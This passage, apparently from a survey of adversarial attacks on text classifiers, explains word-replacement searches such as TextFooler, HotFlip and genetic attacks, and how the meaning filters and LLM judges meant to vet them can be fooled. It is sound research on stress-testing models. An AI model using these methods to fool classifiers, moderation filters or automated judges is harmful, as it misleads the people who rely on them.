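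A Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a complicated distribution, then decides whether to keep the proposed text x′ or stay with the current text x. The probability of keeping x′ is

α = min(1, [π(x′) / π(x)] · [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)]),

where q is the probability that the process proposes one text from the other. The score π is proportional to R + λ·Sim. Sim is the similarity to the original text, λ is a weight, and R is one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label. R has a maximum, which is 0.5 when there are two labels. Once the classifier is wrong, making it more confidently wrong earns nothing, so the search can concentrate on similarity.

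Suppose λ is 1 and each edit is as likely as its reverse. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95% on the original text, so the text's score is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. An edit that lowers the probability to 60% and the similarity to 0.92 scores 1.32, and the attack always keeps it. An edit that lowers the probability to 90% and the similarity to 0.75 scores 0.85, and the attack keeps it 81% of the time. Accepting some edits that lower the score helps the search move on when no single edit would raise it.

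The process can also undo bad edits, because insertions and removals can turn any text into any other. Ni and colleagues call this property aperiodicity, but they prove irreducibility. After a fixed number of steps, the attack returns the successful text with the fewest changes.

The following results are for news articles and a classifier based on DistilRoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Words changed |
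|---|---|---|---|
| Word manipulation process alone | 21.4% | 0.71 | 17.2% |
| BAE | 19.5% | 0.72 | 11.3% |
| CLARE | 71.3% | 0.66 | 14.2% |
| PWWS | 76.8% | 0.73 | 17.9% |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack | 81.9% | 0.80 | 11.0% |

The acceptance rule evidently accounts for most of the attack's success, since the same random proposals succeeded only 21.4% of the time without it. The similarity comparison is less informative because Fraud's Bargain Attack includes similarity in its own score, usually computed with the kind of sentence encoder that Ni and colleagues then used to evaluate it. CLARE also changed more than twice as many words in this comparison as in its own paper, although on a different classifier. CLARE's merges can delete words, and Shao and colleagues cite a 2019 attack that used all three edits, although Ni and colleagues say that nobody had previously combined them.

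Some later attacks have gone back to replacement. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling to choose replacements and restore original words where possible. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) targets large language models by replacing keywords with BERT's suggestions. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) discusses CLARE's insertions, but its example puts the meaningless string "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a favourable review. For recent language models, Zhu and colleagues' test of random fillers is more relevant, though it didn't involve an attacker.

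### When the answer survives too many deletions

So far, the model has changed its answer when it shouldn't. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked for the opposite with a method called input reduction. It repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's prediction and stops before the prediction changes. They define the importance of word xᵢ as

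g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

the fall in the model's probability for its original answer y when xᵢ is missing. To save time they estimated this from gradients. They also searched several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest text that kept the answer.

In one passage, Tesla spends John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. A reading-comprehension model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence. After input reduction deleted every word of the question except "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

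The shortest questions averaged 2.3 words for both reading comprehension and questions about images. In entailment, where Feng and colleagues shortened only the second sentence, it averaged 1.5 words. They then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The models' accuracy on the shortened versions was still 100%, because the method keeps the answer unchanged.

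| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Entailment: first sentence implies the second | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Entailment: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Entailment: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |

The reading-comprehension score measures overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The workers lost little accuracy on neutral pairs, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when a sentence contains too little information.

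Deleting a single word can make a question unanswerable. One passage gives the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. Input reduction first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" A reader can't tell which team the remaining question is about, but the model's confidence in where the answer started rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

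Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. The models had learned from proper questions with definite answers, so their training never taught them to be unsure when a question made no sense. After additional training to make them uncertain about the shortened inputs, the shortest reading-comprehension questions averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. These models predate BERT, so the figures don't show how far someone could shorten a question to a current model.

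### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer doesn't, and undersensitive if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the corresponding adversarial examples fickle and obstinate. Only fickle examples fit the definition of an adversarial example used so far.

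One model can easily have both faults, because it can give too much weight to some words and too little to others. The naive Bayes classifier from the section on misspellings changed its prediction when "marvellous" replaced "wonderful" in "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful". If "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, inserting it before "wonderful" in the original sentence adds log 1 = 0 to the score. The classifier still labels the review positive, although the review now criticises both the plot and the acting.

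Neural networks can learn to rely on a few words that usually predict the answer, even though they can take word order into account. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) illustrates two faults using a question about the largest city in America in the 1790s. Changing "America" to "Canada" made the question unanswerable from the passage, but the model gave the same answer. Changing "1790s" to "nineties of the 18th century" kept the meaning, but could lead the model to a wrong answer.

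Insertions can expose undersensitivity as well. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) used adverbs, negations and other modifiers to change the correct answer to a question about a passage. When models answered the original and a control version correctly but the altered passage incorrectly, 82% of their wrong answers were the answer to the original passage. The models had apparently ignored the modifier, since confusion would have produced a wider range of wrong answers. They had more difficulty with adverbs than with explicit negation.

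*DuReader_robust* (2020), a set of Chinese reading-comprehension questions, tests the two faults separately. Reworded questions test oversensitivity, and passages containing misleading text that resembles the question test whether a model matches words without checking what they mean. The baseline models lost some accuracy on the reworded questions and more on the misleading passages.

A model trained to keep its answer whenever one word of a text changes may also learn to ignore "not". Chen and colleagues found that, in both entailment and paraphrase detection, standard training against fickle examples, where the answer should stay the same, could make models more vulnerable to obstinate ones, where it should change. Their alternative trains on both kinds so that the model learns which small edits should change its answer.

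## How meaning is checked automatically

An attack may try hundreds of edits on a single text, too many for people to read, so it uses automatic filters to reject those that change the meaning. Many edits do change it, because most candidate replacements aren't synonyms and a masked language model may suggest inserting "not".

Each filter measures something that tends to accompany preserved meaning, such as correct grammar or similar wording, so an edit can pass and still change what the text means.

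### Rules about words

A part-of-speech filter accepts a replacement only if it is the same kind of word as the original. This rules out replacing the verb "use" with "exploitation", but it doesn't rule out opposites. *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, shows BERT-Attack changing "rivals the top japanese animations" to "rivals the bottom japanese animations", which the filter would accept because both words are adjectives. The paper's own attack filters by part of speech, but it still changed "the performances are immaculate" to "the script are immaculate", because "performances" and "script" are both nouns.

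The program that labels parts of speech can also make mistakes. TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", and Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun or a verb. According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler lets nouns and verbs replace each other. If so, even perfect labels wouldn't have prevented this change.

A stop-word filter prevents an attack from changing any word on a fixed list of common words. Jin and colleagues give "the", "when" and "none" as examples and use the list to protect grammar. The filter also protects some of the meaning, but only where the words that carry it are on the list. In a review reproduced by Morris and colleagues, a film "dares us to say why either is impossible". TextFooler changed this to "dares we to say why either is conceivable", which reverses the question and breaks the grammar. The filter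 also can't stop an attack from inserting "not", because it covers only words that are already in the text.

A cap on the share of edited words keeps the wording close to the original. With a cap of 10%, an attack can change two words of a 20-word review, and one is enough to reverse its meaning. Film reviews in the IMDB collection average 215 words, and at that length the same cap allows 21 changes. The cap would reject harmless rewordings such as "The story is slight, yet the performances are superb", which changes six words out of nine.

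### Distance between word vectors

Some attacks accept a new word only if the cosine between its vector and the old word's vector exceeds a threshold. Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, using the counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are valid, recall is the share of valid words that the filter accepts, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for guessing.

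| Words to separate from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter removes antonyms almost perfectly because counter-fitting moves their vectors apart. It is poor at removing synonyms in the wrong sense because each spelling has only one vector for all its senses. It does worse than guessing at removing other forms of the same word, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold therefore tends to remove true synonyms before words that differ only in their ending.

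The scores for random words don't show how often a threshold would remove the unrelated words that an attack proposes. An attack takes the original word's nearest neighbours as candidates, so even an unrelated candidate is already close to the original. This is why "soldier" was a candidate for "private" in the spacecraft headline.

### Fluency and grammar

A language model can measure how probable a replacement word is in its sentence. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, used GPT-2 to reject any word whose log-probability was at least 2.0 below that of the original word. If the logarithm is natural, a replacement must be at least 13.5% as probable as the original. This can exclude good but rare synonyms. For example, "commend" might well fail after "I highly".

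Antonyms often pass the GPT-2 filter, because "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does. GPT-2 also bases a word's probability only on the words before it. In one of Morris's examples, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". "Standing" is likely after "Two women are", and the "down" that follows probably didn't affect the filter's result.

Grammar checkers look for known kinds of error. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of handwritten rules for English, along with statistics on rare word sequences and a language model for commonly confused words. It catches many of the errors that attacks introduce. In 3,115 adversarial examples, it found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, compared with 20 in the original texts.

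However, LanguageTool misses most errors in verb endings. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news articles in which it had found no errors and changed the verbs using a rule designed to make the sentences ungrammatical. For example, "IBM to hire even more new workers" became "IBM to hires even more new workers". The rule changed an average of 4.37 verbs per article, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. If each changed verb counts as one error, it missed about 78% of them.

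This weakness adds to that of the word vectors. Morris and colleagues made a stricter version of TextFooler by adding LanguageTool and raising the similarity thresholds to levels fitted to human ratings. The higher word threshold favours replacements that change only a word's ending, and LanguageTool fails to flag many of these changes. Chiang and Lee found that the attack often produced texts such as "turmoil in world oil marketed", where the original had "market". The same attack changed "film" to "films" in the Philip Glass review.

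### Similarity between sentence vectors

The most common check on a whole text uses a sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). The encoder turns the original text x and the edited text x′ into vectors e(x) and e(x′), and the filter accepts the edit if their cosine is above a threshold ε:

Sim(x, x′) = cos(e(x), e(x′)) > ε.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared "This movie is so good" with two edited versions. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gave a similarity of 0.90 when "bad" replaced "good" and 0.89 when "tasty" did. Any threshold low enough to accept the odd but still favourable "tasty" would therefore also accept "bad", which reverses the verdict.

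Simple arithmetic shows why one decisive word has so little effect. Suppose an encoder just averages the vectors of the words, each vector has length 1, and the vectors of different words in the text are at right angles. An attack replaces k of the n words with antonyms, and the cosine between each word and its antonym is c. The similarity is then

Sim = [(n − k) + kc] / n = 1 − k(1 − c)/n.

For the five-word review, one antonym with c = 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90, the same as the USE score. In a 215-word review, the same replacement gives 0.998 because the other 214 words are unchanged. At a threshold of 0.878, which Chiang and Lee list for TextFooler, the attack could replace 52 of the 215 words with antonyms and still pass. USE is more complicated than an average, so the exact numbers will differ, but Morris also notes that a single replacement affects the score less in longer texts.

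The value of c is high because of how encoders learn. Herel and colleagues explain that much of an encoder's training is predicting text from its context, and words with opposite meanings occur in the same contexts. Chiang and Lee add that most encoders were not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Chiang and Lee tested the effect on news articles that TextFooler had attacked. At the positions where TextFooler had changed words, they substituted one to ten words of a single kind, such as antonyms, and measured the similarity with USE. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored the same as synonyms for the right sense. Other forms of the original word scored highest. Even random common words mostly kept the similarity above 0.80. The scores for the different kinds overlapped so much that no threshold could separate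 them.

Newer general-purpose encoders behaved much like USE. Two smaller models with extra training on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but one still couldn't distinguish the senses very well.

The filter can improve word choice. With it, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", but when Jin and colleagues removed it, TextFooler chose "melrose mise". They also found that the share of edited words almost completely predicted the average similarity score, with an r² of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. They take this to mean that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It could equally mean that the score mostly reflects how many words were edited. However, the regression seems to use averages for each model and collection, so it provides little evidence about individual texts.

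### Attacking the filter itself

If a filter wrongly accepts an edit, an attack may count the filter's mistake as an error by the target model. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples. After the edit about the women, an entailment model correctly changed its answer to contradiction, but USE gave the two sentences a similarity of 0.93, so most attacks would have counted the edit as a success.

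To find more of them, Morris searched for texts in which at least three words had been replaced with antonyms but the similarity was still above the threshold. An ordinary synonym attack with the same filter succeeded more than twice as often across the thresholds he tried, and he infers that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the target model. He probably overestimates how well the filters work. Nobody checked the synonyms, which came from WordNet and may have had the wrong sense, so some of the synonym attack's successes may also have changed the meaning.

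Morris also compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts using their BERT vectors. USE did better in all nine combinations of target model and collection, though in one of them by only 0.383 to 0.382 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a set of short captions, BERTScore separated synonym replacements from antonym replacements better, scoring 0.710 against 0.635 for USE. Morris suggests that BERTScore works better for one or two changed words and USE for larger changes.

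Herel and colleagues built an encoder that averages the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It gave "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "so good" and "so tasty" a similarity of 0.95. On short film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 89.0% of the time when this encoder was used to filter edits by meaning, and 96.4% of the time with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Five annotators then judged samples of the results. Based on their judgments, an estimated 61.4% of attacks both succeeded and kept the meaning with the new encoder, compared with 41.5% with USE.

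However, some of the seven classifiers were trained on film and restaurant reviews, so it isn't surprising that the encoder separates praise from criticism. A sentiment classifier doesn't need to distinguish "the acting is wonderful" from "the music is wonderful", so the encoder may do less well on texts where such differences matter.

### A window or the whole text

A small change can be hard to detect when comparing long texts, so some attacks compare only a window around the edited word. TextFooler and BAE use a 15-word window, with seven words on each side of the edited word, while BERT-Attack compares whole texts.

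In the averaging example with c = 0.5, suppose the threshold is 0.96 and the text has 150 words. A whole-text filter would accept 11 antonyms, even if they were all in one sentence. With a window, one antonym gives 0.967 and passes, but a second within seven words lowers the similarity to 0.933 and fails. The window therefore limits changes within each passage more strictly, but it doesn't limit the total number of antonyms. An attack could place 17 antonyms at even intervals, and each would pass.

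Chiang and Lee confirmed that whole-text scores are higher than window scores, but found that neither separated good replacements from bad ones. Morris preferred whole texts because the encoders had been trained on full inputs. Jin and colleagues found that USE was less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 tokens, so short windows may have the same drawback.

### The original or the previous step

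An attack that makes several edits can compare the meaning of each new version with that of the original or of the version before the latest edit. If it uses the previous version, small changes in meaning can add up without any edit failing the check.

With a 15-word text in the averaging example, each new antonym changes one word, so the similarity to the previous version is always 0.967. After nine antonyms, the similarity to the original has fallen to 0.70, but a filter that compares each version only with the previous one would still accept a tenth.

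According to Chiang and Lee, BAE compares each candidate with the text from the previous step, while TextFooler compares it with the original. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler paper also describes a comparison with the original, but its pseudocode compares each candidate with the current edited version. The pseudocode uses the original only at the end, to choose among candidates that already change the model's answer.

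### How much depends on the settings

The settings below are those that Chiang and Lee list.

| Attack | Minimum for word vectors | Minimum for sentence vectors | Text compared | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15-word window | Original |
| Stricter TextFooler | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15-word window | Original |
| BERT-Attack | None | 0.7 or lower | Whole text | Original |
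| BAE | None | 0.936 | 15-word window | Previous step |
| CLARE | None | 0.7 | 15-word window | Original |

Other papers give different values for the same attacks. Jin and colleagues report setting TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between word vectors to 0.7, while Morris and colleagues report 0.5, the value in the table. A minimum of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46° between two word vectors, and 0.5 allows up to 60°. Running "TextFooler" with the looser setting therefore tests a different attack from the one in the original paper, and will probably produce a higher success rate but worse texts.

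Thresholds can also look alike when they measure different things. For an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, Morris and colleagues give a minimum cosine of 0.75, while Chiang and Lee give a distance limit of 0.5. These are the same rule if the distance is the square of the ordinary one, because for vectors of length 1

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

and 2 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5. So 0.5 is a loose limit as a cosine but a stricter one as a squared distance.

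Something similar may explain the figures for sentence vectors. Morris gives a minimum score of 0.5 for TextFooler, and Garg and Ramakrishnan give 0.8 for BAE. If the score is one minus the angle in radians, a minimum of 0.5 allows an angle of 0.5 radians, whose cosine is 0.878, the value in the table. A minimum of 0.8 allows an angle of 0.2 radians, and BAE's figure of 0.936 equals 1 − 0.2/π. If this is right, 0.936 isn't a cosine, and the equivalent cosine would be 0.980, as strict as the stricter version of TextFooler.

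### Entailment in both directions

An entailment filter accepts an edit only if a model judges that the original text and the edited text imply each other. The filter should reject "dog" as a replacement for "poodle", because the implication holds in only one direction. It should also reject "bad" as a replacement for "good", even in a long text, because its decision doesn't depend on how many words the two versions share.

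Even a perfect entailment model would accept some changes of meaning. "Skinny" and "slim" can both truthfully describe the same person, so swapping one for the other might produce two sentences that imply each other, even though "skinny" is unkind. The filter would also reject harmless insertions that add a little information.

Entailment models are themselves easy to fool. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a BERT entailment model on image captions from 89.4% to 4.0%. They also gave examples that had fooled one entailment model to two others, which got 32% to 51% of them wrong, compared with 11% to 16% of ordinary examples. Some of those edits had changed the correct answer, but the result suggests that a filter and a target model can make the same mistakes, especially if both do the same task.

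### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same. They usually check its answers against human ones with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If half of the pairs are equivalent, a kappa of 0.64 corresponds to agreement on 82% of them.

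*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an automatic judge with two human annotators on 150 examples from attacks meant to keep the meaning. The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for the judge, but the annotators' disagreements also make their answers an uncertain standard.

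Agreement with humans can be much higher when the text has not been adversarially edited. In *CIPHER* (2026), a judge that decided whether a model's answer matched a differently worded reference answer had a kappa of 0.91 with human annotators. Agreement also depends on the task. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges scored how well the five answers in each set agreed in meaning. Their scores matched those of human experts for only 66% of the sets, but were within one point for 91%.

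An attacker can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) shows that a minimal change to a text can raise a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. An attack that keeps trying edits until the judge accepts one will tend to find edits that the judge accepts by mistake.

Even without such targeting, a fairly accurate judge can accept many bad edits, because bad edits far outnumber good ones. Suppose 1,000 edits change the target model's answer and 100 of them keep the meaning, roughly the share of acceptable candidates for "team" in the spacecraft headline. A judge that accepts 90% of the good edits and 5% of the bad ones would pass 90 good edits and 45 bad ones, so a third of the accepted examples would be invalid.

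## Choosing which tokens to edit

Even with good candidates and strict constraints, an attack has to decide which words to change and in what combination. If each of the n words in a text has k candidates, each position can hold any of k + 1 words, counting the original. That gives

(k + 1)ⁿ

possible texts, one of which is the original. For a 20-word review with 50 candidates per word, this is 51²⁰, or about 1.4 × 10³⁴. A computer that queried the target model a billion times a second would need about 450 quadrillion years to try them all.

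Constraints reduce the number of possible texts but still leave too many to try them all. If the filters leave only five candidates per word, a 20-word text still has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible versions. If the attack keeps all 50 candidates but may change at most four words, there are about 30 billion. Only the 1,000 single replacements are easy to try exhaustively.

Attacks therefore score each text they try and build on those with the best scores. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses the score 1 − P(y | x′), where P(y | x′) is the model's probability for the correct label y on the edited text x′. A higher score means the model is closer to a wrong answer.

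### Trying every replacement

Greedy search tries every allowed replacement at every position, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats on the new text. For the 20-word review, the first round takes 1,000 queries and the second takes 950, because one word has already changed. If the search has to replace every word, it makes 50 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 10,500 queries. The maximum number of queries grows with the square of the length, so a review twice as long could take 41,000.

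The best first edit may not belong to the best combination of edits. Suppose one replacement lowers the model's confidence in the correct label from 90% to 70%, and another lowers it to 72%. Greedy search continues only from the text with the first replacement. It misses a successful attack if no further edits to that text bring the confidence below 55%, but the second replacement and one more would have brought it to 40%.

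Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best b texts in each round, where b is the beam width. With a width of two, it would have kept both replacements and found the successful pair. It takes roughly b times as much computation as greedy search.

### TextFooler: ranking the words first

TextFooler saves queries by ranking the words by importance before replacing any. It deletes each word in turn and, as in input reduction, scores the word's importance by how far the model's probability for the correct label falls. If the deletion also changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then replaces words one at a time, from most to least important, until the predicted label changes.

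In this example, the model initially assigns a probability of 0.90 to "positive" for the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful". The example's confidence and similarity values are invented.

| Word deleted | P(positive) afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| but | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| each "the" and "is" | 0.90 | 0 |
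| thin | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Deleting "wonderful" changes the prediction to negative, so its importance is (0.90 − 0.35) + (0.65 − 0.10) = 1.10. "But" comes second, but TextFooler drops it because it is a stop word. The order is therefore "wonderful", "acting", "plot", "thin".

1. For "wonderful", suppose the word vectors supply "terrific", "marvellous", "wondrous", "sumptuous" and "wonderfully". The part-of-speech filter rejects "wonderfully", and the sentence encoder rejects "sumptuous".
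2. TextFooler queries the model with the other three. The probability of "positive" is 0.88 with "terrific", 0.71 with "marvellous" and 0.58 with "wondrous". None changes the answer, so TextFooler keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability most.
3. For "acting", the candidates are "performing", "playing" and "interim". The part-of-speech filter rejects "interim", which is an adjective.
4. With "wondrous" in place, "performing" gives 0.46 and "playing" gives 0.41. Both change the answer to negative, so TextFooler now chooses by similarity to the original. "Performing" scores 0.95 and "playing" 0.91, so it returns "The plot is thin, but the performing is wondrous".

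The attack changed two words out of nine, a perturbation rate of 22%. It made 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the replacements. It doesn't query the model on candidates that the filters reject. For the 20-word review with 50 candidates per word, TextFooler would need at most 1,021 queries, about a tenth of what greedy search might use.

This saving has drawbacks. TextFooler measures importance only once, on the original text, although replacing "wonderful" may change how much the other words matter. It also never returns to "wondrous" to check whether a milder replacement would now be enough. Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it but not how much harm its synonyms can do, and an important word may have no damaging synonyms.

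PWWS, the WordNet attack, scores each word by multiplying the effect of replacing it with an "unknown" marker by the effect of its best replacement, according to Yoo and colleagues. PWWS must therefore test every candidate for every word before making any edit, so ranking the words first saves much less work. An attacker with access to gradients can instead rank words by the length of each word's gradient. Roth and colleagues note that this length measures how strongly a word affects the loss, but not which direction a replacement would move it.

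Jin and colleagues reported in 2019 that TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews averaging 20 words. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review on average. On the much longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, and TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review on average.

One experiment tested whether the ranking mattered by replacing words in random order while keeping the share of changed words the same. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on the short reviews and from 12.5% to 80.8% on news articles.

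Yoo and colleagues often found much smaller differences. With WordNet candidates, ranking by deletion succeeded on 54.0% of short film reviews and a random order on 53.4%, probably because they let the random version continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. The order mattered more in some other tests. On Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, for example, the rates were 91.9% and 72.3%. Ranking therefore seems to help most when an attack can change only a few words. Tests that make a fixed number of random edits, as many tests of large language models do, can miss failures that a search would find.

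### HotFlip: estimating the effect from gradients

An attacker with full access to the model can use the gradient estimate from the first section to score replacements without trying them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) do this in *HotFlip*, a method they developed mainly for character edits.

Represent the word at position i as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. Replacing word a with word b subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's. To a first approximation, the loss J therefore changes by

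∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

The model turns a one-hot vector into a word vector by looking it up in a table. If e_b is the vector for b, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vector at position i, the chain rule gives ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ = e_b · g. The same holds for a, so

J(x′) − J(x) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g.

After a backward pass computes g for every position, scoring each candidate takes only a subtraction and a dot product. An attacker can score all 1,000 single replacements in the 20-word review, or all 600,000 from a 30,000-word vocabulary, without querying the model again.

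The formula is exact only if the loss changes linearly between the two word vectors. If d = e_b − e_a, the next term in the expansion is ½ dᵀHd, where H describes how the loss curves. This term grows with the square of the distance between the vectors. As an invented two-dimensional example, let g = (0.8, −0.4) and suppose the loss curves downwards so that the actual change is d · g − ½|d|². The formula then overestimates the change by ½|d|².

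| Candidate | d | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby word | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Distant word | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.40 | 0.15 |

The estimate ranks the distant word first by a wide margin, but the nearby word does more damage. This problem is general. The estimate grows in proportion to the distance in a given direction, so it tends to give the highest scores to the words for which it is least reliable. An image attack can stay close to the original by changing each pixel slightly, but a text attack has to move all the way to another word's vector.

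The estimate also ignores how edits affect one another, so HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each edit and uses beam search to find edits that work well together. In models that read subwords, the tokenizer may split the new word into two pieces, and then there is no single e_b to put into the formula.

For these reasons, an attacker can use the gradient to make a shortlist and then query the model with each shortlisted text. Roth and colleagues describe this procedure in the translation attack by Wallace and colleagues. A shortlist of 20 takes 20 queries instead of 1,000. In the example above, querying the model with both candidates would show that the nearby word is better. Querying also requires producing each edited text, which the attacker can then check against the constraints.

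Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, restrict the candidates to synonyms and apply the one with the highest estimate, without making a shortlist first. They then check whether the model's answer has changed, and recalculate the gradient if it hasn't. They report that this attack is about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier one and about as effective. They tested models that predate BERT and give each word a single vector, so the subword problem didn't arise.

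HotFlip can also estimate the effect of inserting or deleting a character. An insertion shifts every later character in the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a replacement at each of those places and adds up the estimates. With N replacements, the edit vector has length √(2N), because each replacement contributes one −1 and one +1. HotFlip divides the total by this length so that edits don't score higher just because they involve more replacements. Inserting a whole word near the start of a review would shift almost every word after it, which makes a linear estimate even less reliable.

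Even an efficient search finds few adversarial examples when few replacements are acceptable. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to replace words, they required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and word vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film reviews that the model had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier mislabel a review that called a film "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable".

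### Genetic and particle-swarm search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts and combines the better ones. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with 60 copies of the original text and changes one word in each. The attack chooses the word at random, favouring words with more close neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space. It then takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context, and substitutes the one that most raises the probability of the targeted wrong label.

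Each later generation goes through the same steps:

- The attack scores every text by the probability of the wrong label, and stops if the model now predicts that label.
- It carries the best text over unchanged.
- To make each of the other 59, it draws two parents, with probability proportional to their scores. A text that scores 0.3 is three times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.1.
- It builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then changes one more word.

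Suppose the parents are "The storyline is thin, but the acting is wondrous" and "The plot is thin, but the performing is wonderful". They differ in three places, so they can have eight different children. One has all three edits, and another restores the original review. The search can therefore combine edits that it found separately and drop edits that turn out to be unnecessary.

A child can break a constraint that both parents satisfy. If two parents each have 10% of their words changed in different places, a child could have 20% changed. The original versions of this attack and of a particle-swarm attack didn't check for such violations after combining texts, so Yoo and colleagues added the check to both.

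The genetic search succeeded 97% of the time against a recurrent network that classified IMDB reviews, and changed 14.7% of the words. A simpler method, which only repeated the step that changes a random word, succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. Alzantot and colleagues take this as evidence for using a population. However, because the simpler method picked words at random, the comparison doesn't show that a genetic algorithm beats a greedy search that compares every position. The genetic search succeeded 70% of the time on entailment, where the edited sentences averaged only nine words.

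Particle-swarm search also uses a population of edited texts, called particles, but it doesn't produce them from parents. Zang and colleagues applied it to word replacement in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). The search records the best version of each particle so far. In every round, it tries every single-word replacement in each particle and samples one of the results. It then copies some words into the particle from that particle's best version and from the best text that any particle has found.

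With 60 texts, 20 rounds and 50 candidates per word, a genetic search of the 20-word review could take about 60,000 queries, and a particle-swarm search about 1.2 million. Both usually need far fewer because they stop once they succeed.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes GAversary, a genetic search guided by GloVe vectors, and reports that it lowers accuracy more than other leading attacks. Ordinary GloVe vectors place words with opposite meanings close together, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits kept the meaning.

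### Treating the choice of words as continuous

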